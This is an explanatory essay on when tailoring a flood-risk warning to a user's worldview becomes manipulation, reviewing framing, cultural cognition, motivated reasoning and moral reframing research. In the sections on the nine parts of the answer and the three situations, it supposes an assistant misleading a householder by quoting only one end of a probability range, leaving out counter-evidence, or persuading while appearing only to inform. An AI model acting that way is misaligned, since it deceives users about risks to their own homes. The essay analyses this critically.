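# When adapting risk communication to a user's worldview becomes manipulation

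## What can change when a warning is adapted to its listener?

Risk communication means telling people how likely and how severe a possible harm is, and what they can do about it. Examples include the leaflet in a box of tablets and a storm warning on the radio. Experts long saw it as a one-way message from themselves to the public. The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) described it instead as an exchange, which succeeds when the people involved understand the issue better and feel adequately informed, even if they don't agree with the speaker.

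The same National Research Council committee described a problem that persists. Often, only experts can follow a message precise enough to satisfy them. A message for everyone else has to leave things out, and critics can then challenge it as inaccurate, incomplete or manipulative.

A speaker has to choose what to include in a warning, and can do so with a particular listener in mind. Doctors and teachers have long done this one conversation at a time, and AI assistants can do it for many people at once. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) contrasts the "one-size-fits-all" messages of traditional science communication with systems that adjust to each user's knowledge, language and preferences as the conversation goes on. These systems can also adjust to a user's worldview, meaning the person's settled values and beliefs about how society and the world work, including political and religious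 ones. For example, one user might believe that families should look after themselves and that officials mostly get in the way, while another might believe the opposite.

Many warnings rest on a forecast of what will happen or how likely it is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A speaker can use equivalence framing to state the same fact in a logically equivalent form, such as "10% of patients die" instead of "90% of patients survive" an operation. Emphasis framing chooses which true considerations to put first. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of families losing their homes, which a politician can present as a wrong done to children or as a cost to emergency services.

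Values framing is emphasis framing that links the message to values the speaker thinks the listener holds. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *A Theory of Framing and Opinion Formation in Competitive Elite Environments*, note that opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally may depend on whether leaders present it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A speaker who presents the rally as a matter of free speech because they think the listener cares most about liberty is using values framing.

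### The householder

Suppose a householder who prizes self-reliance and distrusts government asks an AI assistant about flood risk. The best available estimate is a 1% chance each year that a flood will reach the house, or 26% over a 30-year mortgage.

The second figure follows from the first. The chance of no flood in one year is 0.99. The chance of no flood in thirty years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 0.74, so the chance of at least one flood is about 0.26. This calculation is correct if the yearly chance stays at 1% and a flood in one year does not change the chance of a flood the next year.

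Both figures are standard in the United States. The U.S. Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that the government chose the 1% flood in the 1960s as the basis for its flood insurance program because it judged this a fair balance between protecting the public and overly strict regulation. *What's Your Flood Risk?*, from the federal disaster agency FEMA, rounds the 30-year figure to 1 in 4 for homes in high-risk zones. *Flood Factor probabilities*, from the nonprofit First Street, gives 26%. So the householder could hear the same number from a source they distrust or from one they might not.

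The estimate is itself uncertain. On one stretch of the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS scientists are 90% sure that the 1% flood would bring the river to between 20.6 and 22.85 feet, so it might or might not reach the floor of a house at the 22-foot mark.

### Nine parts of the answer

An assistant could adjust at least nine things to fit its answer to this householder. A change affects only the presentation if the householder could learn the same facts from either version. Otherwise, it changes what the householder is told.

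| Part | Before | Adapted to the householder | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "mitigation measures" | "getting your place ready" | Presentation |
| Examples | drawing the one marked ball from a hundred | being audited by the tax authorities this year | Presentation |
| Time span | 1% a year | 26% over the mortgage | Presentation, if the yearly figure stays in |
| Consequences put first | damage across the neighborhood | repair bills that fall on you | Presentation, if the rest follows |
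| Value appealed to | doing your part for the town | not having to wait for anyone's help | Presentation |
| Authority cited | FEMA | First Street | Depends on whether the two agree |
| Stated probability | 26% | "nearly even odds" | What the user is told |
| Counter-evidence | "the local river record is short" | left out | What the user is told |
| Recommendation | buy a federal flood policy | raise the furnace and compare private policies | What the user is told |

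The changes in the upper rows are mostly harmless, but each can still mislead. Replacing "mitigation" with plain words loses nothing the householder needs, but replacing a number with plain words may. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) use a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and they note that people vary widely in what they take such phrases to mean. An assistant that replaces "1%" with "very unlikely" therefore gives the householder less information than it had. Familiar phrases can be worse. "100-year flood" suggests that such floods come a century apart, and USGS now encourages people to say "1% flood" instead.

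The tax example comes from First Street, whose table compares a 1% yearly chance with the chance of an Internal Revenue Service audit. If the audit rate is right, the comparison conveys the probability accurately. It may also cause slight resentment, unrelated to flooding, in someone who distrusts government. Separately, the National Research Council worried that comparisons can imply that anyone who tolerates the larger of two risks should also accept the smaller.

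Changing the time span is equivalence framing by Brugman's account, since only the scale differs. But few people can convert 1% a year into 26% over thirty years in their heads, so a householder who hears one figure does not in practice know the other. The right span also depends on the person. First Street's table lists the same risk as 4.9% over five years and 14% over fifteen, and a householder who plans to sell in five years learns little from the 26% figure. Brugman adds, drawing on work by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie, that listeners take the choice of frame as a clue to what the speaker thinks, so an assistant that leads with 26% sounds worried.

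When an assistant chooses which consequences or value to mention first, whether the choice is acceptable depends on what it says next. It may open with repair bills as long as the danger to life comes second. If it never mentions that danger, it is omitting facts, not just reordering them. No speaker can avoid choosing what to emphasize. The National Research Council's committee observed that every message for non-experts highlights something, based on somebody's judgment of what is essential.

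Changing which authority is cited is harder to judge. When FEMA and First Street agree, citing the one the householder trusts seems a small courtesy, though it hides the fact that the distrusted source reached the same number. But they may disagree about a particular house, because First Street models individual properties and includes projected environmental changes. An assistant that switches sources to suit the listener may therefore change the estimate too.

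In the last three rows, the facts given to the user change. "Nearly even odds" could come from the top of an honest range. Suppose the yearly chance is between 0.5% and 2%, which comes to between 14% and 45% over thirty years. An assistant could quote only the top figure to get the householder to act, or only the bottom one to please someone who resents official alarm. Leaving out how short the river record is has a similar effect, because it hides how shaky the estimate is. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues distinguish likelihood, which is the chance of the event, from uncertainty, which is how far the forecaster might be wrong about that chance. A user can be told the likelihood correctly and still be misled about the uncertainty.

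There can be good reason to change the recommendation, unlike its two neighbors. Two people who agree on the 26% may sensibly respond differently, because they differ in what they can afford and how they feel about paying for protection they may never use. Advice that ignores these differences is poor. But FEMA states that anyone who owns a property in a high-risk zone and has a government-backed mortgage must buy flood insurance. For a householder in that position, advice that treats insurance as optional is wrong, however well it suits a taste for independence.

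### Three situations

Whether a given change is acceptable also depends on what the user asked for.

In the simplest case, a householder asks for information, such as whether the house is likely to flood. The assistant's job is then to leave the householder able to choose. The National Research Council's standard is that people should understand enough to make appropriate choices given their own values, and it accepted that a fully informed person may still choose to smoke, skydive or go without a seat belt. By that standard, the assistant has done its job even if the householder understands the 26% chance of flooding and does nothing.

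A householder may ask to be persuaded: "I've put off flood-proofing for six years. Talk me into it." This request covers a one-sided case, including an appeal to self-reliance and a good deal of emphasis. It is much less likely to cover a false number, since most people who want a push still want it to be based on something true.

The assistant might also raise the river when the householder has only asked for help planning a basement workshop. The householder hasn't requested a warning, let alone a persuasive one, but without it could lose the workshop to a flood. Public agencies have also communicated about risks without being asked, with mixed results. The National Research Council recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency urged people to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas, and sometimes to pay for considerable alterations. The agency was acting only on its general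 mandate, but the public largely welcomed the effort. In 1976 the San Francisco office of another federal agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the safety of nuclear power while Californians were preparing to vote on it. Members of Congress were outraged, and the government's auditors issued a critical report.

The committee concluded that officials need the backing of some legitimate public process before they do more than inform people, especially on subjects already in political dispute. An AI assistant has no legislature behind it. Even a flood warning can sound political to a listener who distrusts government if it ends by recommending a federal insurance policy.

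In practice, a listener often cannot tell whether a message is meant to inform or to influence. The committee noted that some speakers exploit this by persuading people while pretending only to inform them. An assistant could do the same by answering the householder's plain question as if they had asked to be persuaded.

### How an assistant comes to know a worldview

So far we have taken the householder's worldview as given. In a real conversation, the assistant generally gets it from one of three sources: the user's own statements, the system's memory, or the model's guess.

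A user can state their worldview in the conversation ("I don't trust FEMA, just give me the numbers") or in a settings box, such as ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply across conversations. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on past chats, saved notes, files and, depending on the user's plan and region, connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. At first, users mostly had to ask ChatGPT to save a detail. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version of the memory system in 2026, describes a background process that goes through many conversations and builds a picture of the user without any such request. A complaint about the county planning office in March could therefore affect an answer about flooding in November. OpenAI lets users see the sources behind a personalized reply but warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped it.

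When a model adapts a warning to its listener, it may guess at views the listener has not stated. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT custom instructions containing four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, without naming a party. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Asked how to improve the world, the version with Republican opinions proposed church programs and secure borders, neither of which the four opinions mentioned. The model had added other views that often accompany those it was given. The study is small, with most questions put only once to each version, and the answers on the effects of climate change hardly differed. It shows that a model can fill in unstated views, but not how often this happens.

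A guess of this kind can stereotype by attributing to one person what the guesser believes about a group. Suppose the householder never mentioned government, and the assistant infers distrust of it from a rural address, a well and a question about generators. Even if seven in ten people with that profile did distrust government, the assistant would be adapting its warning to a distrust the other three don't feel. This householder may have asked about generators because the power keeps failing, and may think well of FEMA because it paid out after the last flood.

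Correcting a model's guess about a user does not always help either. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested three small open models and found that stereotyped hobbies or foods could shift a model's internal representation of a user's gender or race. For some groups, this happened even after the user had stated it outright. The study covered demographic traits, but worldviews are harder to observe than age or gender, so there is little reason to expect guesses about them to be safer.

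More information about the user's group does not solve the problem either. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a demographic profile made the answers of five out of seven models fit users' values better on average, but it did so by treating each person as more like the group's typical member. One response is to stop guessing what the user is like. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which deals with assistants that hear a user's voice, counts adaptation to age or gender as appropriate only when the user explicitly asks for it. Applied to the householder, that rule would let the assistant use a distrust of government that the householder had stated and wanted it to use, but not one it had inferred from a postcode.

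The National Research Council's committee agreed that informing people is always an appropriate aim and that deceiving them never is. It concluded that it could draw no explicit guidelines for the techniques in between, which include most of the nine changes. Whether an assistant can make one of these changes for this householder without manipulating them depends on what the householder asked and how the assistant formed its picture of their values. Philosophers still dispute the definition of manipulation.

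## Why do people with different values read the same risk differently?

Research on risk perception suggests that people judge a warning partly by what it would mean for their way of life if it were true. A clear warning may therefore fail because it offends the listener's worldview, and wording that fits that worldview better may get it a fair hearing. This gives an assistant a reason to consider a householder's distrust of government when wording a flood warning.

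### From cultural theory to cultural cognition

In their cultural theory of risk, set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people cannot worry about every danger, so they pick out the ones that help defend the kind of society they prefer. Douglas had earlier described social life along two dimensions, group and grid. Group is how clearly a person is inside or outside a bounded community, and grid is how far privileges and obligations fix the person's role. A trader with few fixed ties has a motive to play down the hazards of industry because those hazards justify restrictions on trade, while a member of a close community of equals has a motive to stress them because they can be held against the powerful.

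Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues developed a theory called cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they identify with. They measure those values with two questionnaires. One places people between hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the other places them between individualism and communitarianism, the view that society should secure its members' welfare.

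The process starts when neighbors and coworkers take a person's position on a risk as a sign of whose side that person is on. Disagreeing with one's own side can then damage relationships. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City whose coworkers might shun him for worrying about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who would fare no better for calling the scientific consensus a hoax. A mistaken view of the climate does almost no harm to the person who holds it, because one person's opinion or vote does not change the temperature, so each does best by agreeing with their friends. Without noticing, they look for evidence that supports the group's position, accept it readily and explain away the rest, which is called identity-protective reasoning. It may serve each person well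 while leaving the public unable to agree about a danger that everyone shares. Kahan and his coauthors offered this as their best provisional account and asked for experiments to test it.

The account fits the householder less well, because a householder who is wrong about the river suffers the consequences. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) reviews research on such personal dangers, and the results are mixed. During a 2017 hurricane in Florida, residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow an evacuation advisory than residents of Democratic-leaning ones, a gap not seen in earlier hurricanes. But in a Pittsburgh survey, people who saw similar changes in flood risk still differed by party over the cause, with Democrats blaming climate change more than non-Democrats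 did. A householder might therefore accept the 26% chance of a flood during the mortgage and reject only the explanation that came with it.

### Does knowing more science help?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 US adults to rate the risk from climate change between 0 and 10, answer a science quiz and solve fourteen word problems. Concern fell very slightly as science knowledge rose (a correlation of -0.05) and as skill with numbers rose (-0.09). If people dismissed climate change because they could not follow the science, those who knew more science should have been more worried.

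Worldview mattered far more. People in the top half of both the hierarchy and individualism scales rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, while people in the bottom half of both rated it at 7.4. As science knowledge and numerical skill increased, concern rose a little among egalitarian communitarians (0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (-0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the members best equipped to understand the evidence, and the same was true for nuclear power.

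The four-point gap between the groups is large, but the widening is slight, since a correlation of -0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. On one item in the worldview scales, people say whether government should limit individuals' choices for the good of society. Answering no already partly indicates whether someone would welcome climate policy, so the scale may partly record opinions about regulation rather than a deeper outlook that produces them. In the scales' defense, Kahan and colleagues note that the average hierarchical individualist was only slightly conservative, and that the two groups differed more than party and ideology would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. The scales therefore add information beyond party labels, but questions about regulation would do that too.

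In 2017, Kahan and three colleagues published an experiment that seemed to explain the widening. They gave people a table of results and asked what it showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an invented example of such a table, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A common mistake is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the table favors gun control. In the 2017 experiment, people who were good with numbers did better than others on such tables when the subject was a skin cream or when the right answer suited their politics. When the right answer went against their politics, they did no better than others. Kahan and his coauthors called this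 motivated numeracy, meaning that people use their ability selectively to protect what they believe.

That result has not held up well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, and some later researchers describe the outcome as a failure to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class it as mixed, and list one independent success, six failures and two other mixed results. They also ran their own test on 2,355 Americans, with tables about gun control, health care, immigration, policing or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. This advantage was the same whether or not they were good with numbers, and people who were good with numbers did better even when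 the answer was unwelcome. So people do favor their own side, but there is little sign that skill with numbers increases this bias.

### When the remedy is the threat

People may also reject a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. In one (described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century and then evaluated a policy to address the problem. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market and green technology. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

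Liberals did something similar with violent home break-ins. When the proposed solution was looser gun laws, participants who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If half of the largest sample had been Republicans, each of the two percentages above would be based on fewer than fifty people. The idea is still useful to an assistant. A flood warning that ends by recommending a federal insurance policy may make the householder doubt the 26%, although the number doesn't depend on who sells the insurance.

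Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, base a method of communication on a model in which a good message has to get through on two channels. One channel carries facts. The other carries social meaning through cues, such as who is speaking or which remedy they favor, that listeners use to judge whether agreeing would set them apart from their own group.

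They tested the model on about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone read the same article, assembled from two real scientific papers, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than scientists had thought. Beforehand, each person read one of three newspaper stories:

- scientists call for stricter limits on emissions, with pictures of smokestacks
- scientists call for investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to offset warming, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air
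- a town board makes developers post bonds to pay for traffic lights

The participants then judged how valid the scientific article was. The working-paper version, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, reports that the two cultural groups disagreed less after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. Hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 higher on the validity scale, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower.

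Three details weaken this result, which is often taken as the best case for adapting a warning. First, the groups were about as divided after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights, so the congenial message did better than an uncongenial one but no better than a message with no climate content. Second, more than half of the narrowing came from egalitarian communitarians becoming less willing to accept the article, which was the wrong direction if the article was sound. Third, the gap in how dangerous the two groups thought climate change was did not vary significantly between the stories.

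Skuce (2015) argued in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, an article for the climate website Skeptical Science, that the geoengineering story itself bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering, or even to its advocates' opinions. In the story, scientists presented geoengineering as a more effective alternative to even stricter limits on emissions. That is a factual claim about what experts recommend, so the "meaning" channel also carried facts, and on Skuce's account they were wrong. An assistant that told the householder something comparable about flood defenses would be misinforming them, even if they then rated the river data more highly.

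### Loyalty or distrust?

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of this evidence has another explanation. People may all be trying to get the facts right but trust different sources. Both explanations can predict the same behavior.

Suppose two neighbors each think there is a 30% chance that their street is at high risk of flooding, and a federal agency then announces that it is. Both expect the agency to announce a high risk 90% of the time when there is one. The first neighbor thinks it would also announce one 10% of the time when the risk isn't high, and the second, who has heard many warnings come to nothing, thinks 80%. By the rules of probability, the first should now be about 79% sure that the risk is high (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07)) and the second about 33% (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56)). They disagree because they trust the agency's warnings to different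 degrees, though both reasoned equally well and neither is protecting an identity.

Bayes and colleagues cite a study in which 72% of strong Republicans recognized that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves. Those who knew the scientists' view but didn't share it might be guarding their standing, or they might doubt the scientists. Solution aversion could also come from distrust, if a listener suspects that people who want a carbon tax exaggerate the warming to get one. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) raise a related problem in *Reasoning about climate change*. Party membership correlates with what people already believe, so judging new evidence by old beliefs can look like party loyalty.

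The table experiments are harder to explain by trust alone, because participants only had to say what the numbers showed, not whether they believed them. When Stagnaro and colleagues also accounted for people's earlier beliefs on each topic, the advantage for politically welcome answers fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. People therefore do seem to favor their own side to some extent. Nobody has settled how much of the disagreement over actual warnings comes from this favoritism and how much comes from distrust.

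The two explanations call for different help. If the householder fears looking like someone who needs the government, it may help to describe flood-proofing as self-reliance. If they doubt FEMA's numbers, that description won't address the doubt, and it would be more useful to show them the river records and the method behind the numbers, or a second, independent estimate. An assistant that knows only that the householder "distrusts government" can't tell which explanation applies.

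### Does a friendlier warning help people understand?

The experiments on remedies mostly measured agreement, not whether friendlier terms help people understand a message they would otherwise be too hostile to take in, which is the argument for adapting. Campbell and Kay asked whether people believed a forecast, and Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked how valid an article seemed. People can understand a forecast and still reject it, as did many of the strong Republicans who knew what scientists think, or accept one because the remedy sounds pleasant. If an appealing remedy makes a true forecast easier to believe, it presumably does the same for a false one.

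The tables test understanding better because they have a right answer. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used them in two experiments with 974 and 1,004 people in the United Kingdom. The political version used invented data on whether looser rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. In the first experiment, people with low scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism read the table correctly 70.5% of the time when it showed that support had fallen and 52.3% when it showed that support had risen. High scorers showed the opposite pattern, reading it correctly 30.6% and 53.7% of the time, though that difference could have been due to chance.

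The researchers then showed everyone the same table again with an explanation of the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, they put the percentages into the table itself, and the bias shrank substantially without any appeal to people's values. The main comparison used only the people with the highest and lowest scores, about a third of the sample. In the first experiment, high scorers also did much better on one version of the skin-cream table than the other, although the topic isn't political. Despite these flaws, the result suggests that people fall back on their beliefs partly because the numbers are hard to interpret. For the householder, this favors converting 1% a year into 26% over thirty years before trying a message based on their worldview.

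An assistant can also make a warning less threatening without guessing at anyone's values. In their working paper, Kahan and colleagues recommend showing people of every outlook solutions they find agreeable, and regard the full range of responses as a resource. An assistant can give every user the same answer about flood risk, listing federal insurance, private insurance, raising the furnace and moving valuables upstairs, and almost everyone will find something acceptable in it.

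How much more listeners agree with a message that matches their values is a separate empirical question. Even if they agree much more, that doesn't by itself mean they understand it better.

### Is there a neutral warning?

One reply is that the unadapted warning was never neutral. Kahan and his coauthors say of their traffic-light story that in the real world "there is no 'control condition'", because people hear about climate science while arguing over what to do about it. A call for stricter limits on emissions may sound like plain science to someone who already favors them. Even the name a writer has to choose for the subject can suggest a side. Bayes and colleagues report that web searches from mostly Democratic regions of the United States more often use "climate change", and searches from mostly Republican regions "global warming".

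The flood warning also reflects a value judgment, because the 1% standard is a compromise between protection and regulation. Someone who weighed the two differently might draw the "high-risk" line elsewhere. Factual wording doesn't guarantee that people will see a message as neutral, either. In one study that Bayes and colleagues describe, Republicans and independents who did not believe in climate change said they felt manipulated and pressured by a message that only reported how many scientists agree on it, although other studies of such messages had mixed results.

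So the claim is right about the choice of what to measure, what to call it and what to recommend, but not about the answer once those choices are made. Whether a river has a 1% or a 5% chance of reaching a doorstep does not depend on anyone's politics. Every warning also involves some choice of emphasis, but that does not make all choices equally fair.

Most risks never become markers of group identity. Kahan and colleagues note that people of all outlooks mostly come to accept the best evidence on power lines and the side effects of antibiotics, and they regard politically charged risks as the exception. Adapting warnings to people's worldviews could make more risks politically charged. If an assistant tells one neighbor that flood-proofing means not needing the government, and tells another that it means doing their part for the town, it may give them a reason to disagree about flooding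 that they didn't have before.

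## How much does matching a message to values persuade?

On average, people agree slightly more with a message that matches their values. The gain varies widely between experiments, and some found none. A message built on a wrong guess about the listener can persuade less than an untailored one. Most of this evidence concerns messages people wrote before AI systems could write them well.

Many of the experiments test moral reframing, which means arguing for a position the listener would normally reject by appealing to the listener's own moral values. To choose those values, researchers usually rely on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to five main concerns:

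- care, or protecting others from harm
- fairness
- loyalty to one's group
- respect for authority
- purity, which covers both cleanliness and sacredness, and whose violation people often feel as disgust

In surveys, American liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, and conservatives endorse the other three more strongly than liberals do.

### Moral reframing experiments

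Environmental campaigns mostly talk about harm. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) had coders rate 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces for five moral concerns. Care, which includes concern about harm, was the most prominent in both. The researchers suspected that this was one reason the campaigns failed to move conservatives.

In a test of the idea, 308 Americans each read one of three texts. One described the harm people do to nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. Another described how contaminated the environment had become, with pictures of a person drinking dirty water and a forest covered in garbage. The third, for comparison, was a history of neckties.

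Conservatives who read the purity text supported protecting the environment more than those who read about harm (by 0.60 points on the attitude scale) or neckties (by 0.39). They also believed more firmly in global warming, by 0.64 and 0.42 points respectively. Liberals' environmental attitudes were much the same whichever text they read, so the purity text almost closed the usual gap between the two groups.

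Participants leaned left, averaging 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The results for "conservatives" are estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of that average, at about 4.4, which is just past the midpoint of 4. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how strong conservatives would respond.

Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, first checked whether people reframe their arguments without prompting. They asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered successful writers a chance at a $50 bonus. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, while 74% appealed to liberal values and 34% contradicted conservative ones. When 84 conservatives argued to liberals that English should be the official language, 8%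 appealed to liberal values. The writers may not have known what their opponents cared about, or may have been unwilling to appeal to it.

The researchers then wrote the reframed arguments themselves. In three of their experiments, they compared a matched argument with the usual one and measured support for the position on a five-point scale.

| Position | Readers | Usual argument | Matched argument | Gain in support |
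|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Fairness: health coverage is a basic right | Purity: lack of insurance means more "unclean, infected, and diseased Americans" | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the nation | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans | 0.58 |

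A gain of 0.5 would result if half the readers moved one step, such as from "neutral" to "agree". Each experiment had only about 260 to 310 participants, so the estimates are imprecise. The true gain for the Affordable Care Act could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.72.

A matched argument could also do better because the usual one reduces support. To test this, the marriage experiment had some participants read a history of skiing instead. Conservatives who read the loyalty argument were 0.52 points more supportive than those who read about skiing, while those who read the fairness argument were about as supportive as the skiing group. The matched argument therefore seems to have gained support that the usual one did not.

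Christopher Wolsko and two colleagues tested this approach on climate change in 2016. Their message appealed to patriotism, loyalty, authority and purity, according to Sustainable Brands' *Framing the Climate Conversation*. *Green and Good?* (2024), a later experiment on the same question, reports that conservatives responded more favorably to this message than to appeals based on care and fairness. Because the message combined several values, the result cannot show which of them made the difference.

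Later studies with larger samples have produced firmer results. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer, 2023) reports two experiments with 4,138 Americans, the second on a nationally representative sample. Participants read about a fictional Democratic candidate for president in 2020. In some versions, the candidate justified an economic platform by equality and social justice, and in others by patriotism, family and respect for tradition.

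Conservatives supported the traditional-sounding candidate more than the egalitarian one, by 13 points on a 0-to-100 scale in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Moderates also preferred the traditional-sounding candidate, by 5 and 4 points. Liberals supported that candidate slightly less than the egalitarian one, but the difference could have been due to chance. Among all participants, the traditional-sounding candidate led by 5 and 4 points.

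Voelkel and colleagues also tested a much more progressive platform. Support changed by 4 points in the first experiment and by 1 in the second, so the values attached to the platform mattered at least as much as how progressive it was. Conservatives who read the traditional version thought the candidate's values were closer to their own, which may be why they were more supportive. But the experiments included no opponent to dispute the candidate's patriotism, as one would in a real campaign.

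### Averages and ranges

Single experiments can mislead, because striking results are easier to publish. Researchers therefore combine many experiments in a meta-analysis, which requires a common measure of effect size. One such measure is r, the correlation between which message people received and how persuaded they were. An r of 0 means the choice of message made no difference, and an r of 1 would mean it fully determined how persuaded people were.

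*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants in total. The experiments matched messages to people's motives, which include goals and needs as well as values. For example, one message might present volunteering as a way to meet people, and another as a way to help society. The average effect of matching was r = 0.20.

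To see what that means, pick one person at random who read a matched message and one who read the comparison message. With an r of 0.20, the first person would be the more persuaded of the two about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if matching did nothing. (This assumes groups of equal size and answers that follow a bell curve.)

An effect of 0.20 probably overstates what an assistant would achieve. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found larger effects when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, when the matched message fit the situation rather than lasting differences between people, and when researchers created a motive in the laboratory rather than measuring an existing one. None of these conditions applies when an assistant replaces a neutral flood warning with one suited to a householder's lasting worldview.

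O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, on a wider range of choices a writer might face, such as whether to use humor or tell a story. The median effect was about 0.10, half the figure for matching to motives.

They also asked how reliably each choice helped. One of the thirty choices, cultural tailoring, is close to values framing because it adapts the substance of a message to a cultural group. Across 67 comparisons, its average effect was r = 0.073, with a 95% confidence interval (the range where the average itself probably lies) of 0.029 to 0.118. The whole range is above zero, so tailoring probably helps on average.

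The 95% prediction interval, the range where the effect of the next tailored message will probably fall, ran from -0.223 to 0.357. If the effects follow a bell curve, about three in ten tailored messages would persuade less than the untailored version. So even if tailoring works on average, a speaker has little idea whether a particular tailored message will work.

The same was true of most other choices, since 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included zero. Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken specified two conditions at once, such as a particular audience or kind of message for which a technique might work, 99% of the prediction intervals included zero.

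These figures compare two versions of a message and do not measure how well either works. If a plain flood warning and a matched one both persuaded most householders, the difference between them would be small.

### When matching fails or backfires

Reframing climate policy does not always increase support for it. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total. Participants read a case for cutting emissions that stressed lower climate risk, economic gains, stronger communities or better health. None of the other three arguments consistently increased support compared with the usual one about climate risk. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the estimated effects were negative, though they could have been due to chance.

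Bernauer and McGrath suggest that people have already heard so many competing arguments about climate change that one more paragraph hardly affects them. If so, reframing should work better on unfamiliar subjects, so a householder who has never thought about the river may be easier to influence than one who has argued about it for years. But their experiments tested arguments about benefits rather than appeals to moral values, so they are only indirect evidence about moral reframing.

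*Green and Good?* is a more direct test because it measured the values of 715 Americans with a questionnaire, whereas most earlier studies had guessed people's values from their politics. Each person then read either a short statement that humans are changing the climate or the same statement with an argument based on one of the five moral concerns. Matching the argument to a person's values did not increase their support for climate policy. People's values accounted for 29% of the variation in support, while the message they read accounted for less than 1%.

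Mismatches did lower ratings. People who cared little about group loyalty rated the loyalty message as less effective than the plain statement. People who cared a lot about loyalty rated it slightly higher, but that difference could have been due to chance. Ratings of the care message followed the same pattern. However, most participants already supported climate policy, which left little room for any message to increase support.

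In the preprint *Red, blue, and morally alike* (June 2026), Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues report three experiments with 3,455 people. Matching a climate message to each person's own top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and support for policy, among liberals and conservatives alike. Messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

The same experiments suggest why wrong guesses may be common. Care was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. This is compatible with the surveys behind moral foundations theory, because those compare one group with another. Suppose a typical conservative rates care at 5 out of 6 and purity at 4, while a typical liberal rates care at 5.5 and purity at 2.5. The conservative values purity much more than the liberal does, but still values care more than purity. A communicator who knows only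 the difference between the groups might send conservatives a message about purity and miss what matters most to them.

It is harder to explain why conservatives in the 2013 experiment responded to messages about purity but not to messages about care. The sample was small and included few strong conservatives, and views on climate change have become more entrenched since then. A message may also get attention because it is unusual, even if it doesn't appeal to the value the reader holds most strongly.

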